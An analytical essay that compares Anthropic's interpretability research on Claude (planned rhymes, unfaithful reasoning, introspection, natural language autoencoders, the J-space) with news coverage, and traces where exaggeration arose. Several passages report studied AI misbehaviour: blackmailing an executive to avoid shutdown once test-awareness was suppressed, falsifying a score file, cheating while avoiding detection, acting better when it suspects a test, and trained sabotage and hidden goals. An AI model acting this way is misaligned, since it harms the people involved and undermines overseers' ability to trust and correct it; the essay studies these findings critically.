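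| Comparison | Paper | Company post | Story | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chosen examples from one model, with planned words in about half of the poems | "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead" | Kahn: findings apply to "probably most other LLMs" | VentureBeat: AI "secretly plans ahead" |
| Mental states | "Motivated reasoning" on a prompt with a hint | "Fake reasoning", "designed to agree with the user" | Kahn: "capable of lying" | VentureBeat: AI "sometimes lies" |
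| Safety benefit | May catch some problems, but is very likely to miss important ones | Could help find concerning thought processes "with future refinement" | Kahn: "a pathway to solve at least some of these problems" | No direct safety claim in these headlines |
| Novelty | New tools built on earlier work, adding to earlier evidence of planning | "Significant progress" | VentureBeat: shows "for the first time" how these systems make decisions | Kahn: "a breakthrough" |

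On safety, the post was hedged but still more optimistic than the paper. The researchers had one encouraging result, from a model that colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model kept adding unrequested verses to its poems, and suppressing features linked to the goal cut the chance of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. But the researchers knew the goal before they looked. They warned against "exaggerating our methods' readiness" for safety audits, and wrote that finding nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe. Neither the post nor the Time, Fortune and VentureBeat stories included that warning.

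The coverage otherwise handled caveats much as it had in 2024. VentureBeat and Time repeated the post's statement that the method captures only a "fraction" of the computation. Time and Fortune reported that a person needs hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. Kahn also explained that the method ignores changes in attention, which Anthropic had left out of the post. Neither the post nor any of the three stories mentioned that the method had worked on only about a quarter of prompts.

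### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Outsiders can't repeat the Haiku experiments without Claude's weights, but they can run similar ones on open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups, including the research group EleutherAI, have rebuilt the graph method. Other researchers have used simpler techniques that don't require a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train.

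They first had to decide what would count as planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the carrot couplet to separate planning from improvisation. To count as planning, a representation of a future word has to be active early and has to influence the words leading up to it. Three studies in 2026 tested rhymes on a larger scale:

| Study | Open models | What the researchers changed | Result |
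|---|---|---|---|
| Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?* | 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters | The rhyme sound at the end of the first line | Signs of planning in every model, weaker in small ones |
| Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion | Features for the rhyme sound | The rhyme often changed, but the words before it didn't prepare for the new one |
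| Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?* | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion | The activation at the line break | A large effect in only one model, Gemma-3-27B |

Maar and colleagues pointed out that the Claude evidence rested on "a small number of persuasive examples". They used 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families, and steered from one rhyme to another using the difference between the average activations for the two. Without steering, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

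They also tested whether the earlier words in a line prepare for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to complete what was left. If the remaining words prepared for "trick", the model should still tend to choose a word that rhymes with it. All 23 models did this more often than chance.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. In the larger Qwen models, the graphs showed little preparation at the start of the second line. Near its end, features signalling the end of a line caused the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. The models normally rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time, and swapping the rhyme features produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the words the models wrote after the swap didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did.

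Their test differed from Maar's, which may explain part of the disagreement. They kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, and strong steering at that point could hide a small contribution from the earlier words. Ameisen was also a lead researcher on Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers, so one of the company's own researchers helped publish evidence that limits how far its best-known example applies.

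Ma and Rui looked at the line break, where Haiku's plan had appeared. They trained simple classifiers called probes to predict the coming rhyme from the activation there. In the largest model of each of the three families, the probes worked better at the line break than on the words after it. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Up to 63% of lines switched to the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost none did in the other models, even though information about the rhyme was present. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval from 48% to 78%, but the contrast between models is large.

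Maar's results agree with this more than the summaries suggest. Steering on the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. So most of the models seem to keep using the rhyming word itself, while Haiku and a few others move the information to the line break. The studies differ mainly on whether to call the first arrangement "planning".

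There is less evidence of planning outside poetry. The larger Qwen models can choose "an" over "a" because the next word will be "accountant", which is planning one word ahead. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a search for planning sites in small models in which rhyme was the only suitable subject, because code and cooking didn't produce the distinct groups of features that the method needs. The models might still plan in those areas in ways the method can't detect, so rhyme may just be where planning is easiest to see.

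### Are "plan" and "lie" fair words?

"Plan" is a fair word for what Haiku did in the carrot couplet if it means choosing a possible ending and writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Haiku held two candidate endings at once, and that suppressing one changed the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen accept this as causal evidence, but object to using the word "plan" whenever a probe can predict a later word. A model listing even numbers, for example, doesn't need a plan even though its later output is very predictable.

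Some critics doubt that language models can plan at all, arguing that a system that spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. Maar and colleagues reply that rhyming doesn't require much planning ability. People plan ahead when they speak, even though their general planning abilities are also limited. The couplet therefore supports a modest claim about word choice, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could carry out a long project or pursue a hidden aim.

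"Secretly" is harder to defend. The plan is hidden only in that it appears in the model's activations and not in its text. Nobody had asked Haiku what it was going to write, and the researchers found no attempt to conceal it. Hanna and Ameisen's term, "latent planning", doesn't imply a motive. They do see a possible safety risk if stronger models can plan without writing anything down, which is a good reason to study latent planning and to use "secret" only when a model is concealing something.

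On the usual definition, a liar says something they believe is false in order to deceive. The researchers showed that Haiku's written reasoning misdescribed how it got its answer, but not that the model represented the description as false or was trying to deceive anyone. They called this "bullshitting", a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for talk that is indifferent to the truth and contrasted it with lying.

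The headline's word is still partly defensible. Many teachers would call a student dishonest for copying an answer and inventing the working, without asking about mental states, and a user who trusts Haiku's working is misled whether or not the model meant to deceive. But the same standard would count some harmless errors as lies. When Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path estimating the size of the total and another finding its last digit. Asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add separately. If so, it had no access to the true account and couldn't have been hiding it.

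Chris Olah, who led the research, told Perrigo that people lack "productive language" for these questions and would do better to talk about mechanisms. For the hinted problem, that would mean replacing "sometimes lies" with the experiment's finding that Haiku divided the user's answer by 5 and presented the result as a cosine.

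## Where did headlines about reading an AI's mind come from?

Headlines about reading an AI's mind came from three Anthropic announcements between October 2025 and July 2026, and much of the wording came from Anthropic itself. Its researchers asked Claude about "injected" thoughts. The company said in one post that it could turn thoughts into text, and in a July video that it could find what Claude was thinking but not telling anyone. News outlets added references to hacking, scheming and a ghost in the machine. The experiments tested something narrower, mostly whether researchers could find a concept in the model's activations and whether changing it changed the answer.

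### October 2025: "it noticed"

The introspection study tested whether Claude could report on its own activations. The researchers found the pattern for a concept such as betrayal, added it to Claude's activations and asked whether Claude noticed anything unusual. The same kind of steering produced Golden Gate Claude. In one trial, they injected a pattern for text in capitals. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, Claude then reported "an injected thought related to the word 'LOUD' or 'SHOUTING'". It reported this before the pattern had visibly affected its output, so it wasn't inferring the answer from its own writing.

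Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported the injection in about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and layer. When the researchers injected nothing, the models consistently reported nothing unusual. In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, this would mean 20 correct reports and no false alarms. Claude would miss most injections, but its positive reports would still be informative. Some "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety training, often raised false alarms.

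The Decoder's *Language models can perceive some of their own internal states* describes a strange failure in which Claude denied noticing anything after researchers injected the concept "ocean", then started describing oceans as calm. At high strengths, the injected concept took over Claude's answers, which the researchers called "brain damage".

The experiment can't verify everything in even a correct report. Claude wrote that it was experiencing "something that feels like an intrusive thought about 'betrayal'". The researchers knew they had injected the concept of betrayal, but they could not verify that Claude felt anything or that the thought was intrusive. The question may also have suggested the wording. In a later version of the test, which Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) reproduces, the prompt tells Claude that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind.

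The phrase "intrusive thoughts" still made it into a headline, Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*. VentureBeat's headline was that scientists had hacked Claude's brain and "it noticed." "Hacked" is an odd word for a company adjusting its own model, and "it noticed" leaves out that Claude didn't notice in four of five trials. The article itself was better, because it gave the 20% success rate early and quoted Jack Lindsey, who led the research, warning people not to trust what models tell them about their reasoning.

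Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) had the more modest headline but never gave the success rate. It said that models could answer questions about their internal states "with surprising accuracy". It also attributed to Lindsey, without quotation marks, the claim that they were starting to be introspective "like humans". The article did explain that models trained on human writing can sound introspective without being so, and that Claude wasn't becoming sentient, but it added "Yet." after saying that this wasn't chatbot consciousness.

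Lindsey told Axios that he avoids "self-awareness" because of its science-fiction associations. Anthropic used "introspective awareness" instead, but VentureBeat put "genuine self-awareness" in a subheading. At IBM, Brodsky reported that the effect appeared only rarely, but the headline, *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, doesn't suggest that.

### May 2026: thoughts as text

A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder with a passage of prose in the middle. One copy of a model, $A$, writes a description $z$ of an activation $\mathbf{x}$, and a second copy, $R$, rebuilds the activation from that alone. In outline, training makes this error small:

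$$z = A(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = R(z), \qquad \text{error} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2$$

The error measures how well $R$ can rebuild the activation from the text, so a low error doesn't show that the text is true. Suppose an activation contains a planned rhyme, and the description is "The model plans to end on 'rabbit' and is enjoying the joke". If $R$ ignores the part about the joke, deleting it won't reduce the error, so training puts little pressure on $A$ to leave it out. The two copies could also develop a private code in which "joke" signals a rhyme, which would rebuild the activation well but mislead human readers. Since $A$ is a language model, its mistakes will usually be as fluent as its correct descriptions.

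The most widely repeated figure was how often Claude suspected it was being tested. ClawdBytes' *We can now read what Claude is thinking* (2026) reported that, across several evaluations, the descriptions showed Claude suspecting a test in 16–26% of cases without saying so. In real conversations, the figure was under 1%. The gap shows that the descriptions don't mention tests indiscriminately. But the percentages count descriptions that mention a suspicion, and nobody has an independent count of Claude's suspicions to compare them with.

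The announcement on the forum LessWrong, which Machine Herald quoted, said only that the method suggests Claude "suspects" it is being tested more often than it lets on. ClawdBytes went further and concluded, "The model knew." The figures don't measure behaviour, but ClawdBytes also took them to mean that Claude behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching. An experiment that Anthropic published in July did measure behaviour.

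The descriptions can still help auditors decide where to look next. Machine Herald reports that when Mythos Preview, a pre-release version of Claude, cheated on a training task, the descriptions referred to avoiding detection.

Anthropic's own title for the post gave headline writers most of what they needed. The title ended "Turning Claude's Thoughts into Text" when instagraham shared the post on a discussion site (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Glitchwire published *Anthropic Just Read Claude's Hidden Thoughts For The First Time* (2026) the same day, although Anthropic had already titled its March 2025 post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. ClawdBytes qualified its headline with "kind of".

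Outsiders can test the method themselves. Commenters on the discussion site noted that Anthropic had released trained versions of it for open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

### July 2026: how the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, works like this:

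1. Take the activation at one layer and calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change the final layer, at the current token and at later ones. These sensitivities form a table called a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts. One prompt's table mixes what a concept generally leads the model to say with how that prompt happens to use it, and averaging keeps the general part.
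3. Multiply a new activation by the averaged table. This skips the remaining layers and estimates their usual effect.
4. Apply the model's own final step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and sort the tokens.

As a formula, for the activation $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\right)$$

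$J_\ell$ is the averaged table, "norm" is a rescaling, $W_U$ turns the result into scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities without changing their order.

For a toy version, ignore the rescaling and let the activation be (1, 3). The final step reads the first number as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "ant". Reading the activation directly would give "ant". But suppose the later layers usually double the second number and swap the two:

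$$J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Unlike the J-lens, the older logit lens reads the activation directly, so it often produces nonsense in early layers. The Hugging Face article compared the two on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using a sentence about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

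Claude's version of the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it in the middle layers. The researchers then measured how strongly the activation pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, Claude answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

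The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance in the activations. *别睡了，Anthropic今天凌晨发的东西，可能是AGI竞赛的分水岭* (Max, 2026), an article on the Chinese portal ifeng, wrongly reported that Anthropic had found the "physical location" of thinking. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a place, because its directions run through the same units that carry everything else.

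### How often did the swaps work?

On 50 prompts with an unspoken middle step, like the spider one, the swap produced the new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also tried to rule out the possibility that the swap worked only because the "ant" direction included part of the "6" direction. Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model works out the animal first.

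In a harder test, the researchers checked whether different parts of the model use the same representation. If they do, a single swap of France for China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The researchers tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the swap was applied at double strength. Chance would produce very few successes, so the results are evidence that parts of the model share representations, but at ordinary strength the swap failed more often than it worked.

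Anthropic's company post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the France example, in which every answer changed correctly, but omits the 76 of 192 figure. Swaps worked most reliably for countries, but readers of the post could easily think the France result was typical. The Axios, Next Web and Decoder stories also omitted the figure, but the Hugging Face article included it.

Other experiments give stronger evidence that the J-space has a special role. The researchers split the pattern for a concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. They asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping only the J-space part for that of another item put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

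The researchers also gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. The Decoder reported, slightly inaccurately, that Claude attributed the text to Hugo.

The post also describes introspection less carefully than the paper does. It says that Claude, when asked for its thoughts, "will tell you what's in the J-space". Claude named an injected concept in most of the July trials, compared with 20% in October, but the tests differed. In July, the researchers wrote the opening of Claude's answer, which claimed to have detected a thought. When they injected nothing, the most likely next word was "elephant". If they kept that opening when they injected concepts, as the set-up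 suggests, the July figure measures whether Claude can name a thought, not whether it notices one.

### Did the lens catch Claude plotting?

The Next Web ran the most dramatic headline, "Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude's unspoken thoughts", followed by "Then it caught the model scheming". The article's introduction said the tool "reads Claude plotting blackmail before it types a single character".

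In the test behind this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As Claude read the emails, "leverage", "blackmail", "threat" and "survival" appeared in the J-space, but in 180 ordinary runs it never attempted blackmail. A reader who notices that a story is heading towards blackmail will also think of the word, and the lens can't distinguish noticing an opportunity from planning to take it. The paper blurs this distinction by describing words such as "leverage" as the model's "strategic deliberations".

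The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared too. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to being in a test, Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, about 7%. This result provides the behavioural evidence missing from the May percentages. Anthropic reasonably concluded that Claude's good behaviour "may have been driven in part" by knowing about the test. The Next Web called the finding "a hidden willingness to coerce".

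The Next Web reports that Claude openly said the set-up was a test in 71% of the ordinary runs, but in only 3% after the suppression. Anthropic writes that Claude had "privately" noticed the set-up, but in most of the ordinary runs Claude also said so in its output, and the lens just showed the recognition earlier.

Anthropic had a better example of catching misconduct from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. When asked to improve a system's performance, the model edited a score file, and "manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it typed the false values. Falsifying the file was misbehaviour regardless of what the word meant. The lens also found "fraud" and "secretly" in a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code, on requests where the output looked normal.

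Park (2026), in *Inside Claude's Hidden Mind*, called the lens the first working method for catching deception from the inside, but Anthropic had already used natural language autoencoders for this two months earlier. The Next Web was more careful later in its story, warning that well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space and that a plan built around a phrase may appear only in pieces. Noise is another reason why a word's absence from the lens's output is weak evidence. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported that noisy positions in the text corrupt the original lens's average, and that their improved version finds the intermediate steps more reliably.

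### From a workspace to consciousness

According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processes. Gurnee and colleagues used the theory as a checklist, asking whether some of Claude's representations, but not most, are available for report, deliberate control and flexible reasoning.

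Philosophers call this kind of availability access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences that feel like something. The paper takes "no position" on how the two are related. The company post says early on that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything, and later discusses the question in a separate section.

This distinction was less clear on social media. Tahir (2026), in *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, quotes a post on X in which Anthropic explained that thoughts become "consciously accessible" when they enter the brain's workspace, then announced "something similar in Claude". Both statements are defensible, but together they prompt people to ask whether Claude is conscious, and Anthropic didn't say in them that the experiments can't answer that question.

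On the day of the announcement, Axios wrote that Anthropic "hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything". It also counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper, which shows how prominent the subject is, though some of those uses are in definitions and disclaimers. Six days later, Boykey Sidley's (2026) *Crossed Wires* column in South Africa's Daily Maverick had the headline "AI and consciousness — a ghost in the machine finally emerges". The page also has a milder title, "a window into machine thinking". By August, Bergmann (2026) found in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that both supporters and critics often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models were conscious. He wrote that Anthropic was actually drawing an analogy.

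The main documents mostly kept that analogy within bounds:

| Document | Title or headline | A limit it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | "Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models" | It takes no position on experience |
| Company post | "A global workspace in language models" | The lens finds only concepts that match single tokens |
| Axios | "Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder" | Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels anything |
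| The Next Web | "…Then it caught the model scheming" | Watching the J-space won't catch every scheme |
| The Decoder | "Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable…" | Claude's workspace lacks the brain's feedback loops |
| MIT Technology Review | "Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts" | The lens is "a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp" |

The flashlight comparison came from Tom McGrath, an outside expert at the interpretability company Goodfire, and The Next Web repeated it from MIT Technology Review. The magazine's story, *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts* (Heaven, 2026), described the findings as ranging "from the mundane to the unnerving". The Next Web credited MIT Technology Review with reporting the work first, but the magazine's story is dated 9 July, three days after Axios' story.

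The Decoder's headline, *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, was the most misleading about the method, because the J-lens produces ranked lists of single words, not sentences. But the article had the bluntest passage on consciousness, where The Decoder wrote "Not much, really" about what the research means for that debate.

A subtler fault in two headlines is that they present the structure as something Claude made, when Anthropic had written that it emerged during training. Axios used the phrase "carved out", and Tom's Guide wrote in the headline of *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* that the AI "created its own brain space".

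The company post said a mental workspace "appears to be a general solution that intelligent systems arrive at". The evidence doesn't support this general claim well. Anthropic ran its experiments on Claude models, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on an open model, but these are all language models. The only other example is the brain, and the workspace theory of the brain is still disputed.

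### Two neuroscientists go further

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory behind the experiments, made stronger claims than Anthropic's researchers did. In their invited commentary, they called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" and wrote that decoding the J-space amounted to "mind reading", a phrase they put in quotation marks themselves. Anthropic published the commentary with the paper, but the company's own post doesn't use the phrase.

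Dehaene and Naccache have two criteria for a conscious machine. Information must be globally available for flexible use, and the system must monitor itself. They judged that Claude meets the first and shows early signs of the second. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience, but Dehaene and Naccache hold that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something. They expect the puzzle of subjective experience to "dissipate" once scientists explain the functions in enough detail.

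That last step comes from their theory, not the experiments. They acknowledge that someone who is sure Claude has no experiences could instead conclude that a workspace isn't enough for consciousness. They also have a stake in a result that favours their theory. Dehaene discloses that Claude Opus 4.8 helped with the first draft.

They also questioned parts of the work. In people, information tends to enter the workspace all at once, which they call ignition, and the first draft of the paper hadn't shown this in Claude. New analyses then found that the J-space settles quickly on one reading of ambiguous evidence. They also questioned its capacity of about 25 concepts, since people hold three or four items in working memory. Further analysis suggested a capacity of about six distinct ideas. Finally, they proposed a test of deliberate avoidance, in which Claude read a passage that implied France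 and had to name a different country. Suppressing "France" in the early workspace layers made Claude fail about five times as often, but barely affected its ability to name France when asked to.

Claude still differs in having no body, no lasting memory that changes with each conversation and no activity that continues by itself between inputs. The Decoder reported these reservations alongside the "landmark" quotation.

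In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study AI consciousness, called the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability had produced. They remained "very uncertain" about experience and also had doubts about parts of the case for a workspace.

Other critics objected to the framing. An essay published by 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026), argued that the paper properly separates function from experience, but then uses its title, theory and analogies to suggest that Claude has an inner world. The essay described this as product marketing that buried the blackmail result. The first point has some force, but the second is unfair because Anthropic's post discusses the blackmail test for several paragraphs and calls the outcome concerning.

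### Should anyone call these patterns thoughts?

The argument for using mental words is that they briefly name real functional properties. "Claude was thinking of a spider" can mean that a pattern linked to "spider" was active, that the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and that replacing the pattern changed the answer. Researchers can test each part. People similarly talk about a computer's memory without supposing that it recalls the past as a person does.

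The vocabulary has also led to successful predictions. If Claude reasons with things it might say, training what it would say about its conduct should also change its conduct. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. On tests without interruptions, its score for fabricated answers fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and its score for deception fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Suppressing the ethical concepts in the J-space undid most of the improvement.

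Critics say the words imply more than anyone measured. *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026), published a month before the J-space paper, argued that interpretability mistakes statistical artefacts for real things. This criticism could apply to a J-lens word, since it labels a direction in an averaged approximation of the model. The swap experiments answer part of the criticism well, because swapping two mere artefacts shouldn't reliably change the model's answer from 8 legs to 6. But they don't show that "thought" is the right name for what the researchers swapped.

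Lindsey told VentureBeat that he could hardly believe the introspection results, but that for every one he also knew "some boring linear algebra mechanism" that would produce it. A mental description and a mechanical one can both be true, just as we can describe a person by their thoughts or by their neurons. The mental description becomes a problem when it adds something that the mechanism doesn't establish.

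"Thinking of a spider" adds little to the finding if the writer explains the swap. "Plotting" adds an intention, "private" adds concealment, and "panic", which the paper classes as an emotional reaction, adds a feeling. When Claude failed to keep a forbidden idea out of its J-space, the lens often showed "damn". Anthropic wrote that it was "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse". The "as though" matters because "damn" often follows mistakes in the human writing Claude was trained on, so the word could appear without any such recognition.

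## Who added the exaggeration: researchers, company or newsroom?

Researchers, the company and newsrooms all exaggerated, but they tended to exaggerate different things. In the ten examples below, Anthropic's papers, posts and staff mostly overstated how widely a result applied or how useful it was. Newsrooms were more likely to add words such as "lies" and "self-awareness".

| Claim | What the evidence supported | Where it first became stronger |
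|---|---|---|
| Steering changes Claude precisely | An exact change to one feature, with side effects that nobody had measured | Paper: steering works in "specific, interpretable ways" |
| Anthropic mapped Claude's mind | Features from one layer, with most probably still missing | Company post, in its title |
| Features "can provide" a test set for safety | A hope, with a condition attached | Company post |
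| The 2024 result was "a major breakthrough" | A known method worked on a much larger model | Interview or story, since Anthropic's public documents offer no obvious source |
| Turning a feature down makes Claude write harmless code | Turning it up introduced a security flaw | Story in Time, perhaps after a briefing |
| Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead" | Planned rhymes in about half of the poems studied | Company post |
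| Planning is "probably happening all over the place" | The same poems | Interview with an Anthropic researcher |
| AI "sometimes lies" | Written working that didn't match the model's computation | VentureBeat headline |
| Claude showed "genuine self-awareness" | Correct reports of an injected concept in about 20% of trials | VentureBeat subheading |
| Claude plotted blackmail | Words such as "leverage" in the J-space, but no attempt in 180 ordinary runs | Paper: "strategic deliberations" |

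These ten claims were hand-picked and stood out because they were bold, so they can't show how often researchers, companies or newsrooms exaggerate. A different ten would give different totals. Several entries are also judgement calls. For example, "Mapping" in the title of Anthropic's 2024 post could describe work in progress, in which case the Axios headline was the first to suggest a finished map.

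### Exaggeration that a comparison with the paper misses

The health studies measure exaggeration against the paper, so they can't detect exaggeration in the paper itself. By that measure, the first row of the table would show almost no exaggeration, because the company's word "surgical" added little to what the researchers had written. In the blackmail row, the blame would move to the newsroom, because The Next Web's "plotting" goes further than the paper's "strategic deliberations", although that phrase already implied a plan.

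*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) uses a stricter test, counting any claim about an AI system's performance or abilities as hype unless sound experiments or mathematical theory support it, whoever makes the claim. It would be hype to say that a model understands language when it has only done well on a multiple-choice exam. Thais argues that researchers start much of the hype, partly because investors expect quick results and reward work that looks new. This definition is hard to apply consistently, though, because people disagree about what would show that a model "understands" something. Comparing a news story with the paper it reports is a narrower test, but two coders can agree on the result more easily.

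Anthropic's papers contain many phrases that this comparison would not flag as exaggeration. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a text in which John wants to be alone, and tested which features made it complete "John feels" with "sad" instead of "happy". The two with the largest effects represented wanting to be alone and sadness. The researchers took the first as a sign that the model had "gotten the gist" of John's remark. A reporter who repeated that phrase would be quoting them accurately.

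In 2026, too, the researchers used strong language before a blogger did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote in their abstract of cases where "Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated", and ClawdBytes later wrote "The model knew". The researchers had some grounds for their wording, since they checked the cases with independent methods, but they also wrote that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions.

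A paper's claims can also be too broad. The J-space paper has "in Language Models" in its title, although Anthropic ran its experiments on Claude. The company's post also refers to "modern language models like Claude". The generalisation in Tahir's report, that modern language models have a hidden workspace, came from Anthropic.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that double meanings of this kind benefit the people who use them. They coined "glosslighting" for giving a familiar word a narrow technical meaning, so that it still suggests the familiar one but the speaker can fall back on the technical one when challenged. One of their examples is an influential paper on chain-of-thought prompting whose title said that the method "Elicits Reasoning", although its text left open whether the network was really reasoning. They don't accuse researchers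 of intending to mislead, because the incentives can produce the same effect without intent. They also think journalists may be justified in adopting terms already used in academic papers.

LaCroix and colleagues explain well how "introspection" got from a paper into headlines. They are less convincing when they treat the term as little more than a redefinition, because Anthropic's researchers compared Claude's reports with the concepts they had injected, so the word referred to an ability they had measured. LaCroix and colleagues also rely on examples and don't test what readers take the words to mean.

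Neither researchers nor newsrooms seem solely responsible for anthropomorphic language. Cheng and colleagues found more of it in news headlines than in abstracts, but over 15 years it increased in the papers while the headlines showed no statistically significant increase. They had only about 3,000 sentences from the news, against about 950,000 from the main set of papers, so they could have missed a modest rise in the headlines.

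### Do the health findings apply to interpretability?

Interpretability news resembles health news in ways that should make company posts influential. Reporters rely heavily on one source, and The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?* calls Anthropic the field's "nerve center". The papers are long and technical, and many of the stories came out within a day. An interview doesn't necessarily add a second opinion, since Joshua Batson gave Fortune a sentence almost identical to one in Anthropic's 2025 post.

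Some stories also copied from the post. VentureBeat's 2024 article on the bridge experiment repeats four full sentences from the post nearly word for word, as well as shorter phrases such as "effectively obsessed". The Dutch team that studied health news noticed the same kind of copying.

Reporters take material from each other, too. GZERO Media wrote that Anthropic had disclosed 10 million features in a blog post, but the post gives no figure more exact than "millions". The New York Times had reported "roughly 10 million", and GZERO probably took the number from there, since it also quoted what Jacob Andreas of MIT had told the Times. Counting the two stories as separate responses to Anthropic's post would therefore overestimate the post's influence.

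Interpretability news differs too much from health news for the odds ratios to apply here. When no journal has reviewed a paper, even a company post that describes it accurately can repeat an exaggeration that a reviewer might have removed.

Anthropic writes the paper and the post, and it sells the model they describe. Universities benefit from publicity too, but they usually have less direct commercial interest in a finding. In its 2024 post, Anthropic wrote that Claude had "a best-in-industry safety profile and resistance to jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but the feature experiments didn't compare Claude with its competitors. In its brochure for business customers, Anthropic presented interpretability as a possible way of "giving businesses the control they need". Working at the same company could also make posts more accurate, because the researchers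 can correct them, but readers can't see whether that happened.

Early access also makes it harder to tell where a claim came from. *AI Is a Black Box* (Levy, 2024), a Wired story time-stamped 11 a.m. on the day of the release, draws on an interview with Chris Olah, so Levy had probably learned about the work beforehand. Health journals also let reporters see papers early, which gives them more time to understand the research. But if a story and a post contain the same strong claim, the reporter may have heard it from a researcher rather than taken it from the post.

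It is still reasonable to expect a company's wording to influence the news and newsrooms to add their own exaggerations, because both happened in the cases above. How often each happens is unknown.

### How much does AI news depend on companies?

Studies of AI coverage in general have found that companies strongly influence what gets reported. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of coverage in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives, and industry sources were nearly twice as common as academic ones, according to the Oxford Martin School's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018).

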